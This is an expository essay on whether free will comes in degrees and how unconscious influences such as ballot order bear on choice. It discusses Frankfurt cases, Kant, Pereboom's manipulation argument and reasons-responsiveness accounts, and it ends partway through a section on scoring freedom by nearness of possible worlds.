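# Degrees of Free Will and Unconscious Influences on Choice

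## What do free will, agency and unconscious influence mean?

Free will is the control over one's choices and actions that people usually think is necessary for deserving praise or blame. Philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether anyone has it, and for most of that time the worry was that earlier events, or God's foreknowledge, settle in advance what people will do. Psychologists and neuroscientists have raised a different worry. They report that choices shift with things the chooser never noticed or would consider irrelevant, such as the order of names in a list or a picture shown too briefly to see. An influence on a choice is unconscious if the chooser is unaware of the factor involved or of its effect on the choice.

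*Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, 2022) discusses a voter in a polling booth, a case presented here with a few details added. Nora plans to vote for Doyle in a California school board election. In the booth she hesitates, thinks again about what each candidate has promised on class sizes, and after a few minutes votes for Marsh, whose name is first on the ballot. Nobody has pressured her, and the choice feels like her own. Later she learns that the order of the names helped determine her choice. If Doyle had been listed first and everything else had been the same, she would have voted for Doyle.

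Was Nora's choice less free than it seemed, in that she had less control over it? And was it less her own, in that something other than her aims and intentions helped produce it? These questions can have different answers. A shopkeeper who empties the till for an armed robber has very little freedom, but the intention she carries out, to stay alive, is entirely her own.

Ballot order affects how people vote. Before each election, California's Secretary of State draws the letters of the alphabet at random, and candidates are listed in that order, so a place at the top has nothing to do with merit. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used this lottery to study more than 29,000 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Candidates at the top took 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap exists because candidates in smaller races are more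 likely to be listed first and also get larger shares of the vote. Adjusted for the number of candidates, the advantage of being listed first was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. It was larger for low-profile offices such as clerk or school board, and too small to distinguish from zero in races for mayor. Evidence from other elections is more mixed. The MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects* describes a study by Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick that found a substantial effect in 48% of 118 Ohio races in 1992, but also notes other research that found little evidence of any advantage.

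A gain of 1.4 points means a net shift of about fourteen votes in a thousand, and election returns cannot show whose votes shifted or what those voters noticed. The case stipulates that the order swayed Nora, but no actual voter could learn this about themselves from such data.

### Two ideas of freedom

Definitions of free will refer to praise and blame to specify how much control free will requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science ties free will to what the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls "basic desert". In this sense, a person deserves blame just because of what she did, regardless of whether blaming her would do good or harm. A judge who jails a thief because he deserves it in this sense assumes that he had free will, while a judge who jails him only to deter others need not make that assumption.

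The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) distinguishes two common views of what makes a choice "up to" the person. One is that a choice is free if the person was able to choose otherwise, and the other is that it is free if she was its source. Many philosophers combine the two.

The ability to do otherwise is hard to define. One proposal, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, is that Nora could have voted for Doyle if she would have done so had she chosen to. Nora meets this condition, since nothing physically prevented her from marking Doyle's name. But so does a man whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outdoors. He would go if he chose to, yet he plainly isn't free to go. Examples like this have pushed many philosophers towards a stricter test, under which the person must have been able to choose differently with everything up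 to the moment of choice held fixed. For Nora, "everything" includes the printed ballot, so the question is whether she could still have voted for Doyle with Marsh's name on top.

Harry Frankfurt gave the main reason for looking to the source of an act instead of the person's alternatives. In a Frankfurt case, an unused back-up device removes a person's alternatives without affecting what he does. In John Martin Fischer's version, a surgeon called Black has secretly put a mechanism in Jones's brain that will make Jones vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides on Clinton by himself, so the mechanism never acts. He could not have voted otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would be without the device. If so, responsibility depends on how the act came about.

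Critics answered with a dilemma about the sign that Black's device is meant to detect. If the absence of that sign guarantees that Jones will decide on Clinton, then something fixed his decision beforehand, and anyone who thinks this rules out free will has no reason to grant that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones can still decide on Bush without any warning, so he still has an alternative. Defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid the dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether they succeed.

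Nora seems to have had alternatives, since both names were on the ballot and she had time to choose. Whether she was the source of her vote is more doubtful, because it was partly the result of a lottery of letters, which has no connection with anything she cares about.

### Determinism, and why it is a separate worry

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago already settled how Nora would vote. Peter van Inwagen and others used this idea to develop what philosophers call the Consequence Argument. Nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from these two, so nobody has any say over what they do.

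Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Those who think that people do have free will, and that some choices are not determined, are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to politics. Other incompatibilists conclude that nobody is free. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. They think the laws of nature are not constraints, and that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges reduce a person's freedom but ordinary causation does not.

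Nora's problem arises whether or not determinism is true. If determinism is false and her vote stayed open until the last second, Marsh's place at the top of the list could still have made her more likely to pick Marsh. If determinism is true, compatibilists will say that she can still be free, so long as the causes of her vote worked through her own thinking in the right way. Marsh's place on the list looks like a cause that did not. As Mudrik and colleagues point out, unconscious effects might determine a choice or only make it more likely, and the worry is the same in both cases. The worry also doesn't depend on whether decisions are anything more than events in the brain. It is a further worry for everyone except people already convinced that no choice is ever free.

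### Agency, intention and reasons

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved, usually through one's own aims and intentions. Nora acts when she marks her ballot, but not when a crowd carries her through the door. An event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of a person who intentionally turns on a light and, in doing so, unintentionally alerts a burglar. Similarly, Nora intentionally voted for Marsh, whose name was first on the ballot, but she did not aim to vote for the first name.

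An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides the action. It is more than a strong desire. On Michael Bratman's influential account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), people who intend something are committed to it, which means they tend not to reopen the question and they start to work out the means. Nora walked in with an intention about the near future, to vote for Doyle. She then reopened the question, settled on Marsh, and carried out the new intention as she made the mark. Philosophers disagree about what else an intention involves, and the answer affects how far an unnoticed influence can make an act less one's own.

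The kind of reason that matters for free will is a consideration that counts for or against an action. In everyday speech, a reason can also be whatever caused the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes both of these from a third sense, the reason for which a person acts. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that is a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her reason for acting, but it does not count in favour of the tax. Marsh's place on the ballot was neither a reason to vote for Marsh nor Nora's reason for doing so, though it helps to explain her vote.

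The influence is troubling because Nora would reject the order of the names as a reason for her choice. If she had learned instead that a half-forgotten talk about Marsh's work with local schools had influenced her, she might not have minded, since she would have given that work weight anyway.

Someone can respond well to reasons even when an irrelevant factor affects their choice. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons (receptivity) and to act on them (reactivity). If Nora had heard on the way in that Marsh had stolen from a school fund, she would have seen that this counted against Marsh and voted for Doyle. Many compatibilists think freedom consists in a capacity of this sort. Most incompatibilists agree that freedom requires it but think it requires more.

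Not every choice uses that capacity. Nora's was a deliberate decision, one based on reasons. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins makes an arbitrary decision, one made without a reason to prefer either option. The difference matters for the evidence because in many laboratory experiments people make arbitrary decisions, such as whether to press a left or a right button.

### Having control and feeling in control

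Nora felt in control throughout, but that feeling is weak evidence that she was. In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2026) defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. He distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what. The sense can be mistaken in both directions. People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, make movements towards nearby objects and experience them as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that they control events on which they have no effect.

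The feeling can also shift in healthy people. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone else moved participants' hands to point at an icon. Participants felt more as if they had made the movement themselves when they had heard the icon's name just beforehand. Even then, their ratings never passed the halfway point of the scale, so the feeling was stronger but still well short of complete.

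A common explanation of the sense of agency shows why that feeling could not have warned Nora about the order of the names. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it predicts the result and compares the prediction with what the senses detect. A sense of agency accompanies a match. Nora's hand moved to the box beside Marsh's name and a mark appeared there, as predicted. The comparison covers the movement and its result, but not how she came to prefer Marsh. Haggard regards the model as incomplete, partly because people also infer after the event that they must have done something. But Nora could correctly infer that she cast the vote and still learn nothing about the order of the names.

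### What a person can be unaware of

Nora's choice was not "unconscious" in most senses of the word. Mudrik and colleagues distinguish five ways consciousness can enter into a decision, and only one was missing from hers.

The most basic form of consciousness is being conscious at all, which a person in a coma is not. Nora was conscious in this sense, since she was awake and thinking. The rest of the classification concerns what a conscious person is aware of. The test for awareness is whether she has access to the information, regardless of how it feels to have it.

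Nora can be aware of the factors that bear on her decision. Some are external, such as the candidates' promises or the layout of the ballot. She saw the names and could have said afterwards that Marsh's came first. Other factors are internal. If she had worked a long shift, her tiredness might have made her less patient with the lower part of the ballot, and she might or might not have noticed that she was tired. A free choice can hardly require awareness of every factor, since nobody can be aware of all the earlier causes, including the draw that put M ahead of D.

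Awareness of the outcome means knowing what one has decided and that one is carrying it out. Nora knows that she voted for Marsh. A voter who misreads the form and fills in the wrong box without noticing does not know how she voted, so she cannot reconsider that vote.

Nora lacked another kind of awareness, that of the link between a factor and the outcome. She knew that Marsh's name came first and that she had voted for Marsh, but she did not know that the name's position had contributed to her vote. Similarly, a shopper who buys a snack bar from the middle of the shelf may know where it was and still think he bought it for the flavour.

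The last kind is awareness of the act of deciding. Nora stopped, weighed the candidates and knew that she was making up her mind. A man who has voted for the same party for thirty years may mark its box without noticing that he is making a decision. Mudrik and colleagues distinguish awareness of deciding from reflective awareness, in which the person also judges that she is deciding consciously. People rarely make that judgement, even about choices they regard as free, and none of the studies in the review tested for it.

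The distinctions matter because experiments on "unconscious influence" differ in what participants are unaware of. When researchers flash a word too briefly for anyone to see, participants are unaware of the factor itself. When researchers rearrange a shelf or change the default option, participants can see the factor but don't notice its effect on their choice. Mudrik and colleagues sorted about 60 papers this way and found that the second pattern was by far the most common. They chose the papers as examples, so the tally is a rough guide to the field. Their chart has a separate category for studies in which researchers assumed a lack of awareness without testing it.

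## Does free will come in degrees, or is there a threshold?

Marsh's place at the top of the ballot seems to have taken away some of Nora's control over her vote, though not much. She could still read the names, weigh what she knew about the candidates and change her mind. If freedom comes in degrees, as height does, her vote may have been slightly less free than one the order did not sway. If freedom instead requires only enough control to pass a threshold, a small loss usually makes no difference, just as a candidate who wins a seat in parliament by one vote is as much a member as one who wins by ten thousand. A small loss would matter only if it took someone below the threshold, in which case her choice would not be free at all.

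### Partial blame in ordinary life and in court

People blame each other to different degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two friends who each promise to collect someone from the airport and fail to turn up. Marcia has serious but not debilitating depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas remembered his promise but wanted to watch a favourite film he had already seen many times. Marcia's depression doesn't excuse her completely, but most people would resent her less than they would resent Thomas. Coates and Swenson conclude that she is less responsible than he is.

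In *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, Joe Saunders compares two people who each steal a chicken, one of them after someone has drugged her. The drug might have taken away all of her control, most of it or only some. The more control she lost, the less responsible she seems for the theft.

Lawyers had to decide what to do about such people, because a court must reach a verdict. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale accepted that insanity could be partial, either confined to one subject or mild in general, but he thought partial insanity excused no offence. The Scottish lawyer George Mackenzie disagreed in 1678. He argued that since the law spared people who were completely mad, by "the rule of proportions" it should punish less severely those whose melancholy merely clouded their reason.

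Scottish courts moved in Mackenzie's direction. Their insanity defence stayed all-or-nothing, but in capital cases juries could convict and recommend royal mercy, and judges sometimes advised them to do so. In *HM Advocate v Dingwall* (1867) the judge invited the jury to convict the accused of culpable homicide instead of murder, because his state of mind was an extenuating circumstance even though it fell short of insanity. Culpable homicide allowed more flexible sentencing, so the jury's verdict could now open the way to a lighter punishment, which previously only the Crown could grant. In England, a lawyer proposed in 1883 that juries should have a third verdict for people who were guilty but whose self-control was diminished by insanity. Parliament did not introduce a defence of diminished responsibility until the Homicide Act of 1957, and it applied only to murder.

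In *R v Campbell*, an English case from the 1980s, a man killed a hitchhiker, and it emerged on appeal that epileptic seizures had damaged his frontal lobes. The damage substantially impaired his ability to control his emotions, process information and appreciate what he was doing. He seems to deserve neither full blame nor a complete excuse, and his case shows why lawyers wanted an option between guilt and acquittal.

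Punishment can vary for reasons unrelated to freedom. A thief who takes more may deserve a longer sentence without having been any freer. But the harm in Campbell's case was as great as in any other killing, and the damage to his control seems to be what lessens his blame. His case is therefore better evidence for degrees of freedom than an ordinary difference in sentencing.

### Why the conditions for freedom suggest degrees

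Amaya (2023), in *"Free Will" is Vague*, argues more generally that freedom seems to come in degrees. A choice is free because it meets certain conditions, and on most accounts of free will it can meet them to a greater or lesser extent. Philosophers usually treat freedom as a yes-or-no matter, which Amaya attributes to their long argument with sceptics, because it has kept attention on whether anyone is free at all.

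If freedom is the ability to do otherwise, it is easy to see why it might come in degrees. People with compulsive urges find it hard to do otherwise, people with well-trained self-control find it easy, and most others fall somewhere in between. Libertarians can add that causes may leave a choice more or less open.

Compatibilists who explain freedom by reasons-responsiveness need degrees for a different purpose. They must count some unreasonable choices as free, or nobody could freely do anything foolish, but they must also exclude people who respond to reasons only now and then. The philosopher Michael McKenna contrasts Handy, who washes his hands compulsively and can only occasionally respond to a reason, with Dandy, who cares about looking clean but sometimes leaves his hands dirty. Both men respond to some reasons, but Dandy could respond to a wider range of them, which is a difference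 of degree.

Harry Frankfurt's theory of freedom also moved from a sharp line toward degrees. In 1971 Frankfurt held that people act freely when they act on a desire they want to be moved by. An addict who gives in to a craving he hates does not act freely. But people can also feel partly alienated from their wants about their own desires, and Frankfurt soon amended the theory. Philosophers who followed Frankfurt have tended to speak of how far a person identifies with a motive, or how far an act expresses the self, both of which can vary by degree.

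Even Peter van Inwagen, who limits free will to a small number of deliberate choices, accepts that there is a continuum between acting automatically and making a choice. At one end is a driver thinking about lunch who moves off when the light turns green. At the other is a young official who sweats for thirty seconds over an enormous bribe and then takes it. Van Inwagen doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two. Amaya asks a question that van Inwagen did not address: if some cases fall between automatic behaviour and choice, do some also fall between unfree and free?

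### The case for a threshold

John Martin Fischer accepts that the conditions for freedom vary but denies that freedom must vary with them. Amaya illustrates the objection with college admissions. Some applicants have much better records than others, but the college either accepts each one or doesn't. In the same way, every choice that meets the conditions well enough might be equally free.

The usual definition of free will fits the idea of a threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science refers to the "kind and degree of control" that blame requires, and if blame requires a certain degree, a person either has enough control or doesn't.

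Responsibility can have a threshold even if blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson note that Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold this view. It implies that Marcia and Thomas are equally responsible, because both have enough control to be open to blame, but that Thomas deserves more of it. A killer with diminished responsibility might likewise be fully responsible but less blameworthy, which would make the name of the legal defence misleading.

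This is the best version of the threshold view, but it leaves open why Thomas deserves more blame. Both friends made the same promise and left someone stranded. Coates and Swenson trace the difference to reactivity. Marcia recognised her reason to go to the airport, but her depression made it harder to act on it. So the capacity that puts both friends over the threshold also explains why Thomas deserves more blame, because he had more of it. Once the defender of a threshold accepts this, the dispute about Marcia and Thomas is largely about whether "free" should mean having enough control or should also reflect how much control a person has.

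The views differ more seriously over people just below the proposed threshold. If the threshold exists, these people deserve no blame, but if freedom is simply graded, they deserve nearly as much blame as people just above it. Mackenzie's rule of proportions is much easier to defend on the graded view.

### Kant's all-or-nothing freedom

Immanuel Kant's theory seems to rule out degrees of free will both above and below the threshold. Kant believed that natural causes determine everything people can observe, including human behaviour, so someone who knew enough could predict a person's conduct as reliably as an eclipse. He nevertheless thought that people could be free, because he believed that behind the world they experience there is a reality outside space and time, where natural causes do not operate. Kant called the freedom that people might have there transcendental freedom, the power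 to begin a series of events without anything in the observable world determining them to do so.

Kant applied this to a man who tells a malicious lie. An investigator could trace the lie to his bad temper, his circumstances and the life he has led. Kant held that people rightly set all of this aside when they blame him, and that at the moment he lies "it is entirely his fault". Saunders argues that such a theory cannot make sense of lesser degrees of responsibility. The drugged chicken thief was only partly in control. A fourteen-year-old thief is less responsible than an adult but more so than an eleven-year-old. Someone who needs medication to keep her agency may lose it and regain it within a week, which is hard to reconcile with a freedom that exists outside time.

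Kant himself later wrote that people should judge responsibility partly by the size of the obstacles someone had to overcome, so that an act done in agitation is judged differently from one done after cool deliberation. To fit this remark into Kant's theory, the philosopher Claudia Blöser proposes that people are fully accountable once their observable capacity for rational action passes a certain threshold, while the praise or blame they deserve varies with the strength of the inclinations they had to resist. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's view. Blöser keeps accountability all-or-nothing on the grounds that nobody wants their status as a person to be easily questioned.

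Saunders replies that people can be careful about questioning someone's status without making it all-or-nothing, and that Kant's theory does not support the rest of the proposal. Someone who exercises transcendental freedom is independent of every determining cause in the observable world, so a bad upbringing or a strong temptation cannot make the act any less the person's own. Nor could anyone measure the obstacles, because on Kant's view nobody ever observes freedom struggling against inclination. Another defender of Kant, Patrick Frierson, suggests that properly working mental faculties are at least markers of freedom, but concedes that a being could have either without the other.

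Saunders is sympathetic to libertarian freedom but objects to Kant placing it beyond experience. The same problem affects any view that defines freedom as complete independence from ordinary causes, because complete independence cannot come in degrees. Such a view can still hold that there is a threshold, but it cannot explain why injury, age or drugs would move anyone towards it.

### Graded, threshold and vague

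Three claims are easy to confuse at this point:

- Freedom is graded: one choice can be freer than another.
- Freedom has a threshold: there is a level of control above which a choice counts fully as free.
- The word "free" is vague: some choices are borderline, and no further inquiry could settle whether they are free.

Whether a property comes in degrees and whether it has a sharp threshold are separate questions. College admission has a sharp threshold and no degrees, while tallness comes in degrees and has a vague boundary. Adulthood is a useful comparison for freedom because, as Amaya points out, all adults may be equally adult, yet no exact moment turns a child into an adult. Legislators can set a legal age, but they choose it for practical reasons and could have chosen another.

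Amaya replies to Fischer that even if all free choices are equally free, the threshold between free and unfree must be vague, because the available ways of drawing the line are either imprecise or arbitrary. Probability is precise, and some libertarians hold that a choice is free only if its probability beforehand was less than one. But no particular figure seems important enough to separate people who deserve blame from people who don't. The difference between moral and self-interested reasons does seem important, and it may be sharp. Yet someone can respond to moral reasons very well, fairly well or hardly at all, and the theory sets no standard for how well is well enough. Philosophers who count the imagined situations in which a person would respond must likewise decide how many are enough.

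Fischer has argued similarly against incompatibilists that our status as agents should not "hang on a thread", such as whether the laws of nature make an outcome certain or only 99% probable. The objection is also a problem for Fischer's own threshold if that threshold is sharp, because a tiny change in someone's responsiveness to reasons would then take them from full responsibility to none.

Amaya's argument rests on a survey of existing theories, so it cannot rule out a principled line that nobody has yet proposed. Someone could also accept that "free" is vague and still believe in a sharp line. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have exact boundaries that speakers cannot know. On this view, some exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Few people find this easy to believe about baldness, and it is harder still to accept about blame,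 because it would mean that a difference no judge could ever detect sometimes determines whether a person deserves punishment.

If Amaya is right, some wrongdoers are neither clearly responsible nor clearly excused, and more evidence about them won't settle the question. Courts would have to decide by convention how to treat them, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood. Amaya thinks such conventions could be worth having, for example if they made people more charitable to those whose fault is unclear.

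### Pereboom's four cases

The vagueness of "free" also bears on one of the best-known arguments against compatibilism. Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum meets the main conditions compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons fairly well, and can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

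In Case 1, neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more self-interested, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have decided to kill White otherwise. In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards. In Case 3, Plum is an ordinary person whose family and community rigorously trained him to reason this way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person with an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

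Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He finds no difference between each case and the next that could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not the other. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in any of the four cases because factors beyond his control determine his decision. He adds that it makes no difference that other people control Plum in Case 1, because Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance.

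Some compatibilists have looked for a relevant difference between two neighbouring cases. McKenna thinks this is a losing strategy, because Pereboom can always adjust the cases or insert another one between them. McKenna instead accepts that the cases are alike and works through them in reverse. Someone who begins with Case 4 and has not already rejected compatibilism has no reason to deny that Plum is responsible there. If no step between the cases makes a difference, Plum may also be responsible in Case 1, odd as that sounds.

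Amaya thinks that Pereboom and McKenna are both relying on a sorites, a paradox that arises from vague words. One is a small number, and adding one to a small number seems to give another small number, so every number is small. Starting with a trillion and subtracting one at a time seems to prove that every number is large. Both arguments go wrong in the step they repeat. If "free" is vague, then Pereboom's steps from Case 1 to Case 4 and McKenna's steps back could each look harmless and still lead from truth to falsehood.

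Pereboom had already rejected this diagnosis in 2001, arguing that the cases do not differ in anything that could affect responsibility. A sorites needs small changes that add up, and causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision just as completely in Case 4 as in Case 1. Amaya replies that this assumes what Pereboom has to prove. Determination stays constant, but the outside influence on Plum gradually becomes less unusual and less direct. Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney found that people tend to see a person as less free if he alone is determined than if everyone in his world is, which suggests that how unusual the influence is affects people's judgements.

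Amaya's diagnosis is correct only if Plum's lack of freedom in Case 1 comes from something that fades as the cases go on, such as outside interference. If it comes from determination, as Pereboom believes, nothing fades and there is no sorites. Amaya concedes that the diagnosis has no force against someone who thinks the cases are identical in every way that matters. But the diagnosis does show that the similarity of neighbouring cases cannot by itself settle which factor makes Plum unfree, so Pereboom needs independent support for his claim that determination does.

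### Does Plum decide at all?

In his reply, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) denies that the four cases lie on one scale. He argues that Plum makes no decision in Case 1, free or unfree. Plum is like Nora when the crowd carries her through the door.

The argument starts from a common theory that behaviour is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. An example from Donald Davidson shows why the way they cause it matters. A climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and knows he could do it by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

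Philosophers have also described causal paths that go wrong because they run through someone else's intentions. In an example by Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the movements needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he meant it to do, but whether it moves is entirely up to the scientist. Buckareff thinks that Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists intervene in his brain to ensure that he decides as they want. No such intervention occurs in Case 4, so we can't infer from Plum's failure to act in Case 1 whether determinism is compatible with freedom.

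Buckareff accepts that outside help doesn't necessarily destroy agency. If doctors replaced damaged tissue in Plum's brain with a device that let him make decisions, the decisions would still be his, because the device would serve his purposes and have none of its own. But a device programmed to carry out a surgeon's plans would undermine his agency as much as the surgeon could.

This is a promising way to separate direct manipulation from determinism, but it has two weak points. First, Pereboom's neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts to deliberate. They make him reason more selfishly, but the reasoning that follows still seems to be his. Bad news can also put someone in a selfish mood just before a decision, and we still think the person decided. Buckareff's best answer is that the neuroscientists, unlike bad news, intend a particular outcome and have the power to guarantee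 it. Second, that answer doesn't obviously cover Pereboom's machine, which arose by chance and has no intentions. For that case, Buckareff would have to rely on the broader claim that a decision becomes a different kind of process whenever an outside power takes over guiding it.

The other weakness is that Buckareff discusses only Case 1. A reader who thinks Plum is also unfree in Case 2, where nobody touches his brain after he is made, can start Pereboom's argument there. Fewer readers may share that judgement, but those who do will still need an answer.

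### How a sceptic can accept degrees

Even if Pereboom is right about Plum, it doesn't follow that freedom is all-or-nothing. A sceptic can hold that no one has free will but that it would come in degrees if anyone did. Amaya points out that most sceptics think people lack free will because of how this world happens to be, for example because it is deterministic. In a possible world without that obstacle, people could be free, and those better able to resist pressure could be freer than others.

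The comparison between Marcia and Thomas is therefore no argument against scepticism. The sceptic agrees that Thomas had more self-control than Marcia but denies that either had the kind of control that makes people deserve blame in Pereboom's basic sense. Differences in self-control can still matter to a judge who punishes only to deter, or who has to decide whether an offender needs treatment.

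Some sceptics go further. In *Determined* (2023), Robert Sapolsky denies that humans have either free will or agency. *Undetermined* (2025), a reply, quotes the book's claim that there is "no shred of agency" in human life. A sceptic about free will doesn't need to deny agency. Pereboom, for example, treats Plum as a genuine agent in all four cases. Other sceptics, such as Galen Strawson, think the idea of free will contradicts itself. On that view, no possible world contains free choices, so there would be no scale of freedom for people to be at the bottom of.

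### What people say about free choices

If everyday blame supports degrees of freedom, it matters which choices people regard as freer. In *Responsibility Without Freedom*, Vierkant and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier study of theirs in which lay people rated actions as most free when the person chose without deliberating. Ratings were also higher when the options differed from each other and when participants believed the choice had real consequences, so they didn't simply equate freedom with choosing at random between identical things. These results don't fit very well with what many philosophers would expect, which is that people see deliberate decisions with something at stake as freer.

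In *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will* (2022), Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz suspected that such results arise because people have different intuitions about several ideas that philosophers group together. In two studies of arbitrary and deliberate decisions, they asked separately about free will, freedom, being in control and the ability to decide otherwise. They also compared "easy" decisions, in which one option was clearly better, with "hard" ones, in which neither was.

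Participants gave high ratings for free will, freedom and control whether a decision was arbitrary or deliberate. They thought that people were less able to decide otherwise when a decision was easy than when it was hard, yet they attributed more free will, freedom and control to the easy decisions. For example, if a job applicant has one excellent offer and one terrible one, people apparently think that she could hardly choose the terrible one and that she is very free in choosing the excellent one.

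These findings can't show that freedom comes in degrees. When researchers ask how free a choice was, a lower rating might mean that the participant was less sure the choice was free, not that they thought it was only partly free. People may not even have a settled idea of free will to report. Lam and Yeung, in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and still describe the term's meaning as "nebulous". Amaya's claim is also about "free will" as philosophers use it, so lay usage can't directly confirm or refute it.

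Easy decisions are a problem for ranking choices on a single scale of freedom. If freedom is the ability to do otherwise, an applicant with one excellent offer is less free than an applicant torn between two good ones. If freedom is control, or acting from reasons one accepts, she may be freer. Philosophers who agree that freedom comes in degrees can therefore rank the same two choices in opposite orders.

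## How can freedom be measured by a person's response to reasons?

An applicant with one excellent job offer and one terrible one can hardly bring herself to take the terrible one, yet people regard her choice as very free. This judgement makes sense if freedom depends on how well someone responds to reasons, because she chooses according to the merits of the offers. Many philosophers who think freedom comes in degrees measure it this way, though some ask what a person would have done if her reasons had been different, while others consider only what actually moved her.

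### Enough response to be responsible

The best-known test comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if its mechanism is "moderately responsive" to reasons. The mechanism is the process that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. To test this, we imagine the same mechanism at work in other situations and ask which reasons the person would recognise and which she would act on.

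Fischer and Ravizza demand more of receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, than of reactivity, the ability to act on them. The reasons a person recognises must include some moral ones, and they must form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs. Suppose Eric thinks that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would see no such reason at $1,001 or $2,000, he has not grasped why the price matters. Reactivity need only be weak, meaning that in at least one possible world (a complete way things could have been), the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. Michael McKenna thinks that one world is too few and proposes a somewhat higher standard.

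Marcia, the depressed friend who left someone stranded at the airport, passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. She knew that her promise was a good reason to go, and she recognised that she had been failing other friends too, so her grasp of her reasons was not haphazard. She would also have left her flat if it had caught fire, or if a reliable caller had offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. The same is true of Thomas, who stayed at home to watch a film. The test shows that both friends are responsible, but it can't show that Thomas is more responsible than Marcia.

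### How different would things have had to be?

Coates and Swenson explain the difference between the two friends by how close the nearest possible world is in which each of them acts on sufficient reason. They present this as a measure of responsibility, but it measures control, so it can also measure freedom. If Thomas had felt slightly less lazy, or if something duller had been on television, he would have gone to the airport. Marcia would have left the couch only for something like the fire or the million dollars. Keeping her promise was harder for her, which on this view just means that the worlds in which she keeps it are further away.

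One world is near another if the differences between them are few and minor, such as one more blade of grass on somebody's lawn. But counting differences isn't enough. Suppose a climber reaches the top of a cliff. A world in which he slips and a freak reversal of gravity carries him to the top might match the real one in more details than a world in which he slips and dies, but the second is nearer because its laws of nature are the same as ours. Coates and Swenson conclude that nearness is a matter of overall judgement. They can therefore say that Marcia's world is further away than Thomas's, but they have no unit for measuring how much further.

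Nearness doesn't explain every difference in responsibility. Alexandra is 14 and Davis is 37, and each has robbed a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had known about the security cameras, and they could easily have known, for instance if the cameras had been more visible. They are equally reactive by this measure, but Alexandra seems less responsible. Coates and Swenson trace the difference to receptivity, which can vary in two ways:

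- **Range.** Someone who knows a lot about wine recognises more reasons to choose one bottle over another, and someone who never learned etiquette misses reasons that others see.
- **Intelligibility.** If Larry is short of money and finds $1,000 too much for a ticket but $500 acceptable, he isn't plainly irrational, but his view of prices makes less sense than it would if he balked at both.

Alexandra probably recognises fewer moral reasons than Davis and applies them less consistently. Teenagers also find it harder to control their impulses, so a full account of her case would have to include reactivity.

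If poor receptivity to reasons reduces responsibility, racists might seem to have an excuse, since many of them fail to see that they have reason to treat everyone as equals. Coates and Swenson reply that responsibility also depends on how a person came to be unreceptive. A man who dulled his own moral sense by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts is responsible for the result, just as a man who ties himself to a chair still has his obligations. They accept that a racist who simply grew up in the slave-owning American South is somewhat less responsible than a racist today, though still to blame. This is plausible, but it means that we can't judge how responsible a person is from her present capacities alone.

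Coates and Swenson also don't explain how to combine the two measures. One person might see few of the reasons that bear on her choice but act on every one she sees, while another sees all the relevant reasons but acts on few. Their theory gives no way to decide which of them is freer.

### Turning nearness into a score

Measuring freedom by raw distance can give a low score to someone whose control is perfect. For example, Ines drinks a cup of coffee at home on a quiet afternoon. She has no reason not to, and a lot would have to change before she had sufficient reason to leave the cup alone. If she had such a reason, she would put the cup down at once. But she scores badly, because any possible world in which she has one is far away.

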